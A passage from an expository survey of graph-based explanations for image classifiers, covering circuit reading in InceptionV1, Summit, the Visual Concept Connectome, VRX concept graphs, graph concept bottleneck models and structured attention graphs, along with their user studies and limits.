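The researchers ran the experiment online and had 35 people in each group after removing incomplete and hurried responses from an original 102. After three practice examples, participants looked at six photographs of birds and used the explanation provided with each to predict which of four species the network would choose. Those shown a tree were right 74.7% of the time and those shown weighted sums 62.8% (p = 0.02 in a one-tailed test), a difference of less than one of the six birds. The tree group was also more confident, averaging 3.9 against 3.3 on a five-point scale, and took about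 as long. They rated their explanations as more satisfying and more sufficient in detail, but the two groups' ratings for understanding, completeness and trust did not differ significantly.

So people predicted the network better from trees than from weighted sums, although the trees imitated it less well on average. This is probably because a tree shows which concept to check first and what to do next, whereas weighted sums require a person to estimate several similarities for each species and add them up. The tree stayed on the screen, but participants still had to judge whether a bird resembled the pictures at each node. No group received heatmaps or went without an explanation, and the birds came from sets of only four species because a pilot had shown that larger sets were too difficult.

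## Graphs that follow features from layer to layer

The edges of an explanatory graph record where parts lie relative to each other. Some other graphs instead try to show which features the network uses to detect others. Their nodes are features from several layers, and each edge shows how strongly a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one. A reader can, for example, trace the detection of a dog's head back to the eyes, snout and fur that the network combines to detect it.

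### Reading a car detector from its weights

The most direct source for such edges is the network's own weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read these weights by hand in InceptionV1, a CNN that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They call a set of connected features and the weights between them a circuit. One circuit leads to a car-detecting filter in mixed4c, a fairly late layer.

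A filter has a separate grid of weights for each feature map in the layer before it. Among the features that feed the car detector are windows and wheels. The weights show that the detector responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Here is a small version with invented numbers:

```
Weights for windows     Weights for wheels
 2  3  2                -1 -1 -1
 0  0  0                 0  0  0
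-1 -1 -1                 2  1  2
```

Suppose a car produces a window response of 1 in the top middle cell and wheel responses of 1 in the bottom left and bottom right cells. The output is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If the car is upside down, the same three responses are multiplied by negative weights and add up to −3, which the network sets to zero. At other positions, the filter can cover the wheels with its bottom row or the window with its top row, but not both at once, so the output for the upside-down car never exceeds 4. The two grids therefore encode the arrangement "windows above wheels".

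Olah and colleagues point out that such a reading is falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. They and their collaborators built artificial neurons to replace the network's curve detectors, setting the weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these neurons responded to test curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence, but a curve is a much simpler feature than a car.

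The car circuit also shows a limit of the method. The next layer has no separate car detector, because the network spreads the car feature over several filters that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves filters and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But it is a serious obstacle to interpreting the weights. If a filter with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weights between them stand for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

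### How Summit draws a graph of a whole class

Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons. Summit, an interactive system from Georgia Tech, builds its graphs automatically for every class that InceptionV1 can recognise. It first finds the important filters, then the connections between them, and finally a part of the graph small enough to draw (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019, *SUMMIT*).

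To find the important filters, Summit records the highest value in every feature map for each image of a class. For each image, it converts these values into shares of the layer's total and picks filters from the strongest down, while their combined share is at most 3%. If the strongest three have shares of 1.6%, 1.2% and 0.9%, it picks the first two. A filter's importance for the class is the number of images for which Summit picked it. Hohman and colleagues also considered picking a fixed number of filters per image, but this would work badly for images where one filter dominates or many respond about equally.

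To find connections, Summit applies the later filter's weights to each earlier feature map separately and records the highest value in each result. It treats the five earlier filters with the highest values as the later filter's main influences in that image. The weight of an edge is the number of images in which the earlier filter was one of those five.

In the car example, the highest value is 3 for windows and 4 for wheels. Both values stay the same when the car is upside down, because Summit finds each maximum separately and the two can lie at different positions. A Summit edge can therefore show that wheels feed the car detector, but not that they belong below the windows. Negative weights also tend to disappear, because Summit uses only the highest values.

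The full graph typically has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges. Summit chooses what to draw using Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. It works like a walker who follows edges at random, favoring heavier ones, and occasionally jumps to a node, most likely an important filter. The more often the walker visits a node, the higher its score. So a filter can score highly because many images of the class activate it strongly or because it is strongly connected to other high-scoring filters. In each layer, Summit keeps the top filters that together hold about 7.5% of the layer's total score.

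Summit opens with a map on which each class is a dot and classes that activate similar filters are close together. The user can search the list of classes below the map, or sort it by accuracy or by similarity to the selected class. Clicking on a class opens its graph, which has one row for each of nine layers, with the last layer at the top. Each filter appears as a feature visualisation, a synthetic picture generated to make the filter respond as strongly as possible. Larger pictures mark more important filters, and thicker lines mark stronger influences. Hovering over a filter highlights the lines connected to it and shows the ten patches from real photographs that activate it most. A slider removes the less important filters.

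### Hands in the tench graph

One of the published examples is the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately. Hohman and colleagues followed its graph upwards from the first layer and at first found no filters for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first filters for fish and scales appeared in a middle layer, mixed4d, and they responded only to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. The researchers then found that most of the training photographs showed a person holding a tench. For comparison, the graph for the lionfish, which has venomous spines and is not normally held by people, contained no filters for people.

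Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people detectors to represent the tench. This is plausible, and it would be useful to know for a developer who expects photographs of tench in water. But the graph only shows that filters for hands respond strongly to these images and feed other filters that also respond strongly. Like the explanatory graph, it stops before the class scores, and the researchers do not report switching off the hand filters to see whether the score for "tench" fell.

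The Summit researchers found five filters that responded to irrelevant features whatever the image showed, including one that responded to the image's frame. Because these filters always had high values, Summit's graphs had wrongly shown them as important for many classes. The researchers excluded all five and generated every graph again. Someone looking at a graph could spot that a filter for frames was irrelevant, but a filter for hands would look convincing even if it contributed nothing to the score.

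### Concepts that span several filters

Each node in a Summit graph is a single filter, which is a problem when the filter is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things. One filter in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and in a graph all three would share one node and one set of edges. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead uses concepts as nodes, and each concept can involve many filters.

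The method starts with 50 images of a class. It divides each image into regions according to the responses in the top layer, then divides those regions further according to the responses in the layer below, and so on down. Within each layer, it groups similar regions from all the images, and each group becomes a concept.

Each edge comes from a test of whether the earlier concept affects the later one. In a graph of VGG-16 for the class "tow truck", "wheel" and "asphalt" in the eighth layer have edges to "wheel on the road" in the ninth. To test the edge from "wheel", the method trains a simple classifier to separate wheel regions from random images by their eighth-layer responses, which gives a direction in which responses become more wheel-like. The method then uses gradients to check, for every region in the "wheel on the road" group, whether a small step in that direction would bring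 the ninth-layer response closer to the centre of the group. (The printed formula has the opposite sign from this description.) The edge weight is the share of regions for which it would, so 34 regions out of 40 would give a weight of 0.85. A weight near 0.5 could be chance, so Kowal and colleagues repeat the test with different random images and discard edges whose weights do not differ significantly from 0.5.

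This weight measures how consistently an earlier concept helps a later one, not how much it helps. A concept that helps slightly in every region gets a weight of 1, while one that helps greatly in 70% of regions gets 0.7. A weight well below 0.5 means the earlier concept usually works against the later one, but a reader would see only a faint connection because darker lines stand for higher weights.

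The graph reaches the class score, and Kowal and colleagues tested it against the network's behaviour. When they suppressed one randomly chosen concept at each layer, accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. They also ran each concept's regions through the network on their own, and concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to produce higher scores for it. These results support the concepts and paths as a whole but do not confirm any particular edge.

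### Comparing CNNs with transformers

Because the method does not depend on filters, Kowal and colleagues could apply it to three CNNs and two vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The researchers built graphs of four layers for 50 ImageNet classes.

In all five networks, the early layers had many concepts with weak connections, and the later layers had fewer concepts with stronger ones. By the last layer, about two concepts remained, typically the object and its background. The number of connections per concept fell steadily through the CNNs but stayed roughly constant in the transformers until the final layer. The transformers' edge weights also varied more at the end, so some concepts mattered much more than others. For the tow truck, over half of the late concepts in ResNet50, a CNN, were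 mainly about the background, compared with one in the transformer.

Kowal and colleagues suggest that this selectivity may explain why transformers classify images better. Their comparison can't establish that, since the networks differ in many other ways. The concept counts also depend partly on the method, which drops small groups and uses an automatic rule to decide how many regions an image has. The researchers acknowledge that another rule could produce different graphs.

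They also used the graphs to investigate errors, such as when ResNet50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. Most regions of the photograph were closer to concepts in the rickshaw graph than in the tricycle graph. The wheel and handlebars matched the tricycle, but the background and a collapsible hood matched the rickshaw from the second layer onwards. A developer can learn more from this than from a heatmap of the hood, because it indicates where in the network the error may have begun.

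### Newer graphs and their evidence for an edge

Systems from 2025 and 2026 differ most in the evidence they use to show that one feature feeds another. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses correlation. It gives each filter a score for every concept on a predefined list and draws an edge if two scores in neighbouring layers rise and fall together across images, or if one rises as the other falls. In a network for handwritten digits, an edge might run from "cornered shape" to "digit 7". But the two scores can move together because sevens have corners, even if the later filter doesn't use the earlier one's output. The method also needs networks with an additional trained module, and the researchers tested it on CNNs of three and five layers with concept labels they had written themselves.

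In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) set one filter's output to zero and measure how much each filter in the next layer drops. They draw an edge between two filters if the drop is large enough and the filters share enough of the images that activate them most. The second condition is needed because a strong effect can connect filters with no visible relation. Across four CNNs, removing the filters in an image's circuits lowered the network's highest scores by 8.6 points on average, compared with 2.35 for the same number of random filters. Kwon and colleagues object to the Visual Concept Connectome because its concepts do not correspond to components of the network, which makes it hard to say exactly where a concept arises. But their own nodes are single filters, so polysemantic filters, which respond to several unrelated features, remain a problem.

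Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to deal with such filters. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a layer's responses as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, aiming to give each feature one meaning. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used them to find curve detectors that the earlier study of single neurons had missed. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the network's middle layers, where polysemantic neurons had limited the original circuits work. In one of his circuits, features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animal faces, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs.

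Much of the recent work concerns transformers. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained one autoencoder on image patches and another on whole images, then learned a sparse set of connections that predicts the whole-image features from the local ones. They compared these connections with a list of the parts that belong to each of 11 kinds of object, such as a bird's wing. In the better of two versions, about 90% of the connections were on the list, and they covered 89% of it. This shows that the graph agrees with human knowledge about objects, but it doesn't show that the model computes "bird" from "wing".

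Żukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test the edges of a proposed circuit. They remove the object from an image, run a vision transformer on the edited image, restore the original signals only along the circuit's edges, and check whether the original behaviour returns. This test could reveal an edge that looks sensible but has no effect.

### Size, unclear pictures and intended readers

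A common objection to these graphs is that they grow too large to read. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in an image-generating model, and its graphs have a median of 10,356 nodes for targets in the image part of the model. Merging the nodes that represent the same feature at different positions leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes, but 270,000 to 410,000 edges before further pruning. Merging can also hide contributions that cancel each other out.

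The Visual Concept Connectome's graphs can be much smaller. Its four-layer graphs of ResNet50 contain about 27 concepts on average and take 15 minutes to compute, while graphs of every layer take 36 hours and can have around 20 concepts in a single layer. The four-layer graphs are readable because they skip most of the network, and Kowal and colleagues offer no method for choosing which layers to include. Summit uses cut-offs to reduce its graphs similarly, but does not report how much of the network's behaviour the remaining filters account for.

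The pictures at the nodes can be hard to decipher too. Bozoukov calls the feature visualisations in InceptionV1's mixed4 layers very abstract, and those layers make up five of the nine rows in a Summit graph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested people's understanding and found that natural images helped more than feature visualisations. Summit's photographic patches should therefore help, although users see them for only one filter at a time. The Visual Concept Connectome shows regions of real photographs from the start, but readers still have to work out what up to four regions have in common, and labels such as "wheel on the road" come from the researchers.

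These demands suit people who build or study networks better than people who are only affected by a prediction. Hohman and colleagues made Summit available in a web browser to widen access, but they describe presenting it to machine learning researchers and scientists in industry and government laboratories. They planned long-term studies with these groups but reported no user study, and neither did Kowal and colleagues. The method in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the computed graph.

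Some newer systems include user studies. Benou and Riklin Raviv report one in support of their explanations and concept names. Kwon and colleagues asked 33 people to rate their circuits, which scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for the diversity of the concepts. Over 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% agreed that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. These ratings measure how sensible a graph looks to people, not whether they can use it to predict the network's output.

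## Concept graphs that explain why one class was chosen over another

Each graph made by Summit or the Visual Concept Connectome describes one class. But someone who sees a network classify a fire engine as an ambulance will probably want to know what counted towards "ambulance" and what counted against "fire engine". *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents the Visual Reasoning Explanation framework (VRX), which compares classes in this way. For each class under consideration, it searches the image for a few typical concepts and estimates how much each concept, and each spatial relation between two concepts, counted for or against the class.

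### Finding concepts with ACE

VRX finds its concepts with a version of ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which needs no labelled parts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes and a CNN called Inception-V3. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. It divides 50 photographs into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
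2. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the CNN and records the responses of a late layer.
3. It groups segments with similar responses and discards those far from the centre of their group. Each remaining group is a concept.
4. It gives each concept an importance score, which is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if the layer's responses moved slightly towards the concept.

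In photographs of police vans, for example, asphalt appears often enough to form a concept, while grass that appears in only one photograph does not. The tyres and the police logo were important for the class, but the asphalt was not. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found jerseys in 48.

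People found the concepts coherent. In one test, about 30 participants looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less when they described a concept in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

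The researchers also tested whether the concepts mattered to the CNN. Removing the five most important concepts from test images caused it to misclassify over 80% of those it had classified correctly. They then pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For many classes, the CNN could often recognize these jumbled images without the usual arrangement of parts. It correctly classified more than 40% of them for over half of the classes and more than 80% for 20 classes, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

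### One graph for each possible answer

VRX adds a step before segmentation that uses Grad-CAM to restrict each photograph to the regions that support the class. This is meant to exclude irrelevant background, but background that the CNN relies on can remain. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks*, a later manuscript that builds on VRX, shows graphs for "school bus" and "zebra" that include a patch of foliage and grass, respectively. Regions that count against a class are more likely to be removed, because Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero.

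The four most important concepts become the nodes of the class's structural concept graph. To explain a new image, VRX divides it into patches and compares their responses with the average responses for each concept. If the closest patch is similar enough, VRX counts the concept as found; otherwise, it uses a dummy node with a tiny constant value. VRX repeats this for every class under consideration, so one image can have a fire engine graph, an ambulance graph and a school bus graph.

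The graph has 12 edges, one in each direction between every pair of nodes. Each edge holds the coordinates of its two patches and a trainable number for how strongly one concept depends on the other. People don't specify relations such as "above" or "left of", whereas they do in systems that write spatial relations as logic.

A graph neural network then converts the graphs into class scores. In each layer, every node updates its values using those of its neighbours. In Ge and colleagues' architecture, each node starts with 2,048 values from the CNN and has 32 after three layers, while each edge ends up with five. A graph with four nodes and 12 edges therefore yields 4 × 32 + 12 × 5 = 188 numbers. With three classes, a final layer turns 3 × 188 = 564 numbers into three scores.

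The graph network learns by knowledge distillation, which trains it to reproduce the CNN's outputs, whether or not they are correct. In the ImageNet experiment, the CNN was Xception, and Ge and colleagues used 400 images per class for training and another 900 for testing.

### From "why" to "why not"

To explain an answer, VRX calculates how much each graph contributed to a class score. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, use the same approach and write the contribution as

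*s*ᵢ = gradᵢᵀ *G*(*h*ᵢ)

where *h*ᵢ is the graph for class *i*, *G*(*h*ᵢ) is the list of numbers that the graph network computes from it, and gradᵢ contains the gradient of the class score for each number. The formula multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products. Adding up only the products for one node or edge gives the contribution of that concept or relation. In the architecture from Ge and colleagues, the final layer is a single weighted sum, so all the contributions to a class add up to its score, apart from a constant.

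Suppose that, in one photograph, VRX finds all four fire engine concepts, two of the four ambulance concepts and one of the four school bus concepts. The table shows invented contributions and omits those that each class receives from the other classes' graphs.

| Class | Concepts found | Concepts missing | Spatial relations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 2.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Ambulance | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
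| School bus | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

VRX explains the choice of fire engine by the presence of all four concepts and an arrangement that fits the class. Two concepts, perhaps a wheel and a windscreen, favoured ambulance, but the two missing concepts and the arrangement outweighed them. Unlike a heatmap, VRX can count a missing concept against a class, because the sum still includes its dummy node.

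A contribution labelled "wheel" may not come only from the wheel, because each node's values also depend on its neighbours. VRX compares only the classes that someone selected in advance, so if the CNN almost predicted "tow truck" and that class is not in the set, the explanation will not include it.

### The CNN's reasons and its imitator's

A more serious problem is that all these contributions come from the graph network, which, like any surrogate, can make the same predictions as the CNN for different reasons. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of concept-based methods, discusses VRX among the surrogate models.

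This seems most likely with spatial relations. The graph network receives the coordinates of every patch, so if the ladder is above the wheels in most photographs of fire engines, it can use their positions to predict the CNN's answer. The CNN might give the same answer wherever the ladder was, as Inception-V3 did for many of the jumbled images. The explanation would then show the relation between ladder and wheels as important even though it didn't affect the CNN's decision.

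High fidelity on ordinary photographs can't rule this out, because the two networks would agree on them anyway. A better test is to change the image or the CNN and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* cites Ge and colleagues' experiments on logical consistency and faithfulness as validation of the graphs. It also describes a case where the cause of the errors was known.

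The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, to distinguish toy buses, tanks and other military vehicles. In the training images, each class always appeared in its own pose, but the test images showed every class in all three poses. The concept graphs correctly traced the misclassifications to spatial relations, which mostly counted against the correct class, while most of the concepts counted towards it. People then deleted all the edges from the graphs. The researchers trained a new graph network without them and distilled it back into the ResNet-18, and its accuracy on the test images improved.

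So the graphs can help find and repair a real fault. But this was an easy case, because the bias was in the pose and the edges record positions. A graph network trained on such images could easily learn to associate position with class even if the CNN had not, so the result is weaker evidence that the explanation reflects the CNN's reasoning.

### Editing the graph to change the network

He and colleagues developed this kind of repair into a two-way interface. People inspect the graph for a class, replace concepts that seem irrelevant or too common, and add or delete edges. A new graph network learns to classify images using the edited graphs, and the CNN then learns from the graph network.

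The last step could easily damage the CNN's performance on other classes, so the CNN learns the edited classes from the graph network and the rest from a fixed copy of the original CNN. For example, suppose the original CNN gives three edited classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all other classes together 0.4. If the graph network divides its probability among the three as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their new targets are these shares of their original total of 0.6, or 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06. The other classes keep their 0.4. The CNN also trains on the true labels.

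He and colleagues tested the interface on a VGG-16 network with 30 classes, including tanks, helicopters and aircraft carriers. The network often misclassified three of the carriers. For the Type 001, the researchers replaced a background concept with the ship's island (the tower on its deck) and removed an edge between the deck and the railing. For the Admiral Kuznetsov, they replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number. For the Type 002, they changed only edges.

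| Carrier | Original accuracy | After distillation with unedited graphs | After distillation with edited graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Type 002 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Admiral Kuznetsov | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The middle column suggests that the improvement came from the edits and not just from more training. But the improvement was small. Each class had 70 test images, so the gain is only three to five images per ship. Average accuracy on the other 27 classes hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. The hull number is also a questionable choice. It identifies the Admiral Kuznetsov, a single ship, but doesn't help when the number isn't visible in the photograph.

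*A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* reports larger tests. On six collections of images, including cats, cars and buildings, accuracy on the edited classes rose by 3.3 to 10 percentage points, and each class took about a minute of human work. In another experiment, 22 students without a background in machine learning edited the graphs for vehicles in GoogleNet (also called InceptionV1). For each class, they saw the network's four concepts and 21 others, chose the best four and decided whether to change the edges. Accuracy on vehicles rose from 68.78% to 71.13%, compared with 72.28% after edits by people with machine learning experience. The figures for mammals are less clear, because the paper's text gives a gain of two points but its table repeats the results for cats.

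These experiments measured the network's accuracy, not the students' understanding of it. A student who knows what an ambulance looks like can pick good concepts without working out why the network chose its original four. The gains also don't show that the original graphs were faithful to the CNN, because the new graph network learns from the true labels instead of the CNN's predictions. Better concepts could improve the new network even if the original graph misrepresented the CNN. Neither paper reports extracting a new graph from the edited CNN to see whether the CNN had begun to use the concepts people chose.

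Experts can also choose the concepts before the graph network is trained. *A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts* (2022) uses concepts approved by physicians and connects them with edges that represent their relative positions and correlations known from medicine. This makes the nodes easier for doctors to recognise, but a separate graph network still does the reasoning.

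### Concept graphs inside the classifier

A concept bottleneck model has no such separate imitator. It first gives an image a score for each concept on a list, such as "wings" or "beak", and then uses only these scores to choose a class. Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a graph between the two stages so that related concepts can influence each other. Each layer of the graph updates the concept scores *c* as follows:

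*c*′ = σ(*D*^(−1/2) (*A* + *I*) *D*^(−1/2) *c*)

The matrix *A* contains the edge weights, which the model learns during training, and *I* adds each concept's own score. *D* contains the total weight at each node and keeps well-connected concepts from dominating. The function σ is nonlinear.

Correcting one concept's score can affect several concepts. Suppose "wings" has a score of 0.8 and "feathers" 0.2, and an edge of weight 1 joins them. If we leave out σ, each new score is the average of the two, 0.5. If a person sees that the bird does have feathers and corrects the "feathers" score to 0.8, both new scores become 0.8.

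The graph improved accuracy in most tests. When Xu and colleagues added it to an existing bottleneck model, accuracy rose from 74.69% to 77.95% on a collection of bird species and from 79.01% to 89.25% on flowers, but by less than one point on three other collections. A simple classifier that used the image features directly, without concepts, reached 81.19% on the birds.

Sharing scores between concepts can also make the scores less reliable as descriptions of the image. In the example, the score for "wings" fell from 0.8 to 0.5 only because the score for "feathers" was low. In a version trained with labelled concepts, the graph raised accuracy on bird species from 78.45% to 80.03%, while a measure of how well the model detected the concepts fell from 70.40% to 68.33%.

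The graph is part of the classifier, so researchers can test which edges matter by deleting them and seeing whether the output changes. Xu and colleagues deleted edges one at a time whenever doing so did not lower accuracy. This reduced one graph for birds from 679 edges to 239 and raised accuracy slightly, to 80.40%, so nearly two-thirds of the connections a reader would have seen in the original graph were unnecessary for its performance.

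The edges also differ from those in VRX because they represent learned associations between concepts rather than positions in the image, and their weights are the same for every image. One edge joins "a loud, harsh cry" to "a raucous call", which are nearly synonyms and can't be seen in a photograph. When Xu and colleagues replaced the learned graph with 50 pairs of related concepts suggested by ChatGPT, accuracy on the birds rose from 77.14% to 77.69%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes the graph as given and blocks all other connections, so each concept receives input only from its specified parents. In the model from Xu and colleagues, the network that extracts the image features remains unexplained, so a reader can follow how concept scores lead to a class but not why the image received those scores.

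Xu and colleagues found that corrections to concept scores improved accuracy more with the graph than without it, but no person chose the corrections. For models without labelled concepts, the procedure shifted the scores of misclassified images by the average difference between correctly and incorrectly classified images of the same class. This required the correct class as an input, which a person using the model to identify a bird would not have.

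## Graphs of the image regions that suffice for a prediction

The contributions in a VRX explanation come from a graph network that imitates the CNN, whereas every number in a structured attention graph is the CNN's own output for a copy of the image with most of it covered. Each node is a set of visible regions, and each edge shows how the prediction changes when one more region is covered. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced these graphs because a CNN can often recognise the same picture in several ways. In one example, VGG confidently classifies a photograph of a goldfinch from any one of three regions, but a single heatmap can't show that each region is enough on its own.

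### Finding sufficient regions

The method divides an image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. It then looks for sets of patches that are sufficient for the predicted class, which means that the network's confidence (the share that softmax gives the class) stays at 90% or more of its original value when only those patches are visible:

*f*(*N*) ≥ 0.9 × *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the whole image and *N* is the set of visible patches. If the network's confidence in the whole image is 0.95, the threshold is 0.855. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient explanation if no smaller set within it also reaches the threshold. It need not be the smallest sufficient set in the image, so a set of two patches and a set of nine can both be minimal.

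With 49 patches there are about 560 trillion possible sets, far too many to test. Shitole and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which builds sets one patch at a time and keeps only the most promising ones. The search starts with the highest-valued patches in a heatmap, for example the top three, and treats each as a set. It then makes 15 larger sets from each one, adding a different high-valued patch each time. The network classifies all 45 candidates, and the three with the highest confidence go into the next round. This continues until the sets reach the threshold. With 15 sets in each round, producing a graph takes about 38 seconds per image, compared with less than four for Grad-CAM.

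For about 80% of ImageNet images, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough for VGG's prediction. The researchers also chose patches by their values in two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, a method from the same university that optimises a mask over the image. Ten patches chosen this way were enough for only about 50% of images.

### How many images have more than one explanation

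Many images had several sufficient sets, but the published figures conflict. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets per image when sets could not share any patches, and 4.51 when two sets could share one patch. They also report that, with no overlap allowed, 79% of images had exactly one set, 15% had two and 3% had three or four, which implies an average of about 1.2. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021), a retrospective by one of the researchers, reports that more than 30% of images had several explanations when one shared patch was allowed. This is more consistent with the percentages than with the averages. The number of images in the experiment also differs between the two papers, with 50,000 in one and 5,000 in the other.

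Another group has since confirmed that multiple explanations are common. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the same search on a ResNet50 and found at least two non-overlapping sets in 30% of 3,923 ImageNet images. Their own tool, MultEX, which isn't tied to a fixed grid, found them in 48%. In a photograph of a tennis player that the network classified as "racket", two of the sufficient regions included part of the racket, but a third showed the player's shorts and produced slightly higher confidence than the other two. Someone who saw only one of the first two regions would not have discovered that the network could predict "racket" from the shorts.

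Chockler and colleagues also object that the 90% threshold is too permissive. If the network's confidence in "racket" is 0.40 for the whole image, a region that yields 0.36 counts as sufficient even if another class scores 0.50. With the default threshold, the network ranked a different class first for 6% of the regions that the search found in ImageNet images.

### Building the graph and reading it as a formula

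Showing people every sufficient set would overwhelm them, so the graph starts from three sets, called its roots. The method picks them one at a time, each time choosing the set that shares the fewest patches with those already chosen. It then deletes one patch at a time from each root to create its child nodes, and does the same to the children. It stops at any node where the network's confidence is below 40%.

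Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "goldfinch" with a confidence of 0.95, and the photograph has only two minimal sufficient sets of patches. The patches have names here for convenience, but a real graph shows the patches themselves.

| Visible patches | Confidence | Children after deleting one patch |
|---|---|---|
| head, wing (root) | 0.91 | head 0.35; wing 0.20 |
| wing, tail, feet (root) | 0.88 | wing and tail 0.70; wing and feet 0.62; tail and feet 0.15 |
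| wing, tail | 0.70 | wing 0.20; tail 0.10 |
| wing, feet | 0.62 | wing 0.20; feet 0.05 |

Deleting the wing from the second root lowers the confidence by 0.73, while deleting the feet lowers it by only 0.18. The node for the wing alone has three parents, so the graph is directed and acyclic but not a tree.

Each root is a conjunction, since all its patches must be visible, and together the roots form a disjunction, since any one of them is enough:

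(head ∧ wing) ∨ (wing ∧ tail ∧ feet)

Covering the tail leaves the first conjunction true, so the confidence should stay above the threshold. Covering the wing makes both conjunctions false, so the confidence should fall below it. The formula applies only to this photograph and not to goldfinches in general, since each literal means only that a certain patch is visible.

The graph includes confidences, which the formula leaves out. In one published example, VGG misclassified a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence. Its confidence in "shopping cart" was 52% with only the fence visible, and over 83% with the fence and its reflection. The reflection wasn't enough by itself for this prediction. The graph therefore shows that the network used the reflection as additional evidence for "shopping cart".

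The formula contains no negation, so it is valid only if uncovering more of the image never turns a sufficient set into an insufficient one. This assumption can fail, though Shitole and colleagues consider it reasonable. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a set of pixels that a ResNet50 classified as "ladybug", as it did the whole photograph. Uncovering 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changed the classification to "eft", a young newt. This example used single pixels, so it doesn't show how often the assumption fails for the much larger patches of a 7 by 7 grid.

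How well "and" and "or" describe a network also depends on its design. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, deleted patches from minimal sufficient sets and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. They found about 330 per image for VGG19, 7,268 for the vision transformer Swin-T and 5,360 for ConvNeXt-T, a newer CNN. In VGG19, confidence tends to collapse when part of a conjunction is missing, as the formula implies. In the other two, each patch adds some evidence, so confidence falls gradually and the 90% threshold is fairly arbitrary. The most important cause was the normalisation method, which rescales responses inside the network. Switching to batch normalisation, the usual method in older CNNs, reduced the number of these smaller sets by about 80%.

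### The user study and its ablation

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs with 60 engineering students at their university, aged 18 to 30. They randomly assigned each student to use structured attention graphs, I-GOS heatmaps or Grad-CAM heatmaps. After a tutorial, the students answered questions about ten ImageNet photographs. For each question, they saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which copy the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then again with one, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. They received $10 for taking part.

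For the goldfinch, one copy might show the head, tail and feet, and the other might show the wing, the tail and a patch of sky. Neither combination is in the graph, but the second contains "wing and tail", a node with a confidence of 0.70. The best match for the first is the head alone, with 0.35. A student who noticed this would choose the second copy. Students with a graph could also click on a copy to highlight the nodes that shared patches with it.

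The students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM (p < 0.0001 for both comparisons). Guessing would average five. According to Li, the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while both kinds of heatmap lowered it slightly but not significantly. Li suggests that the heatmaps may have misled people into focusing on a single explanation.

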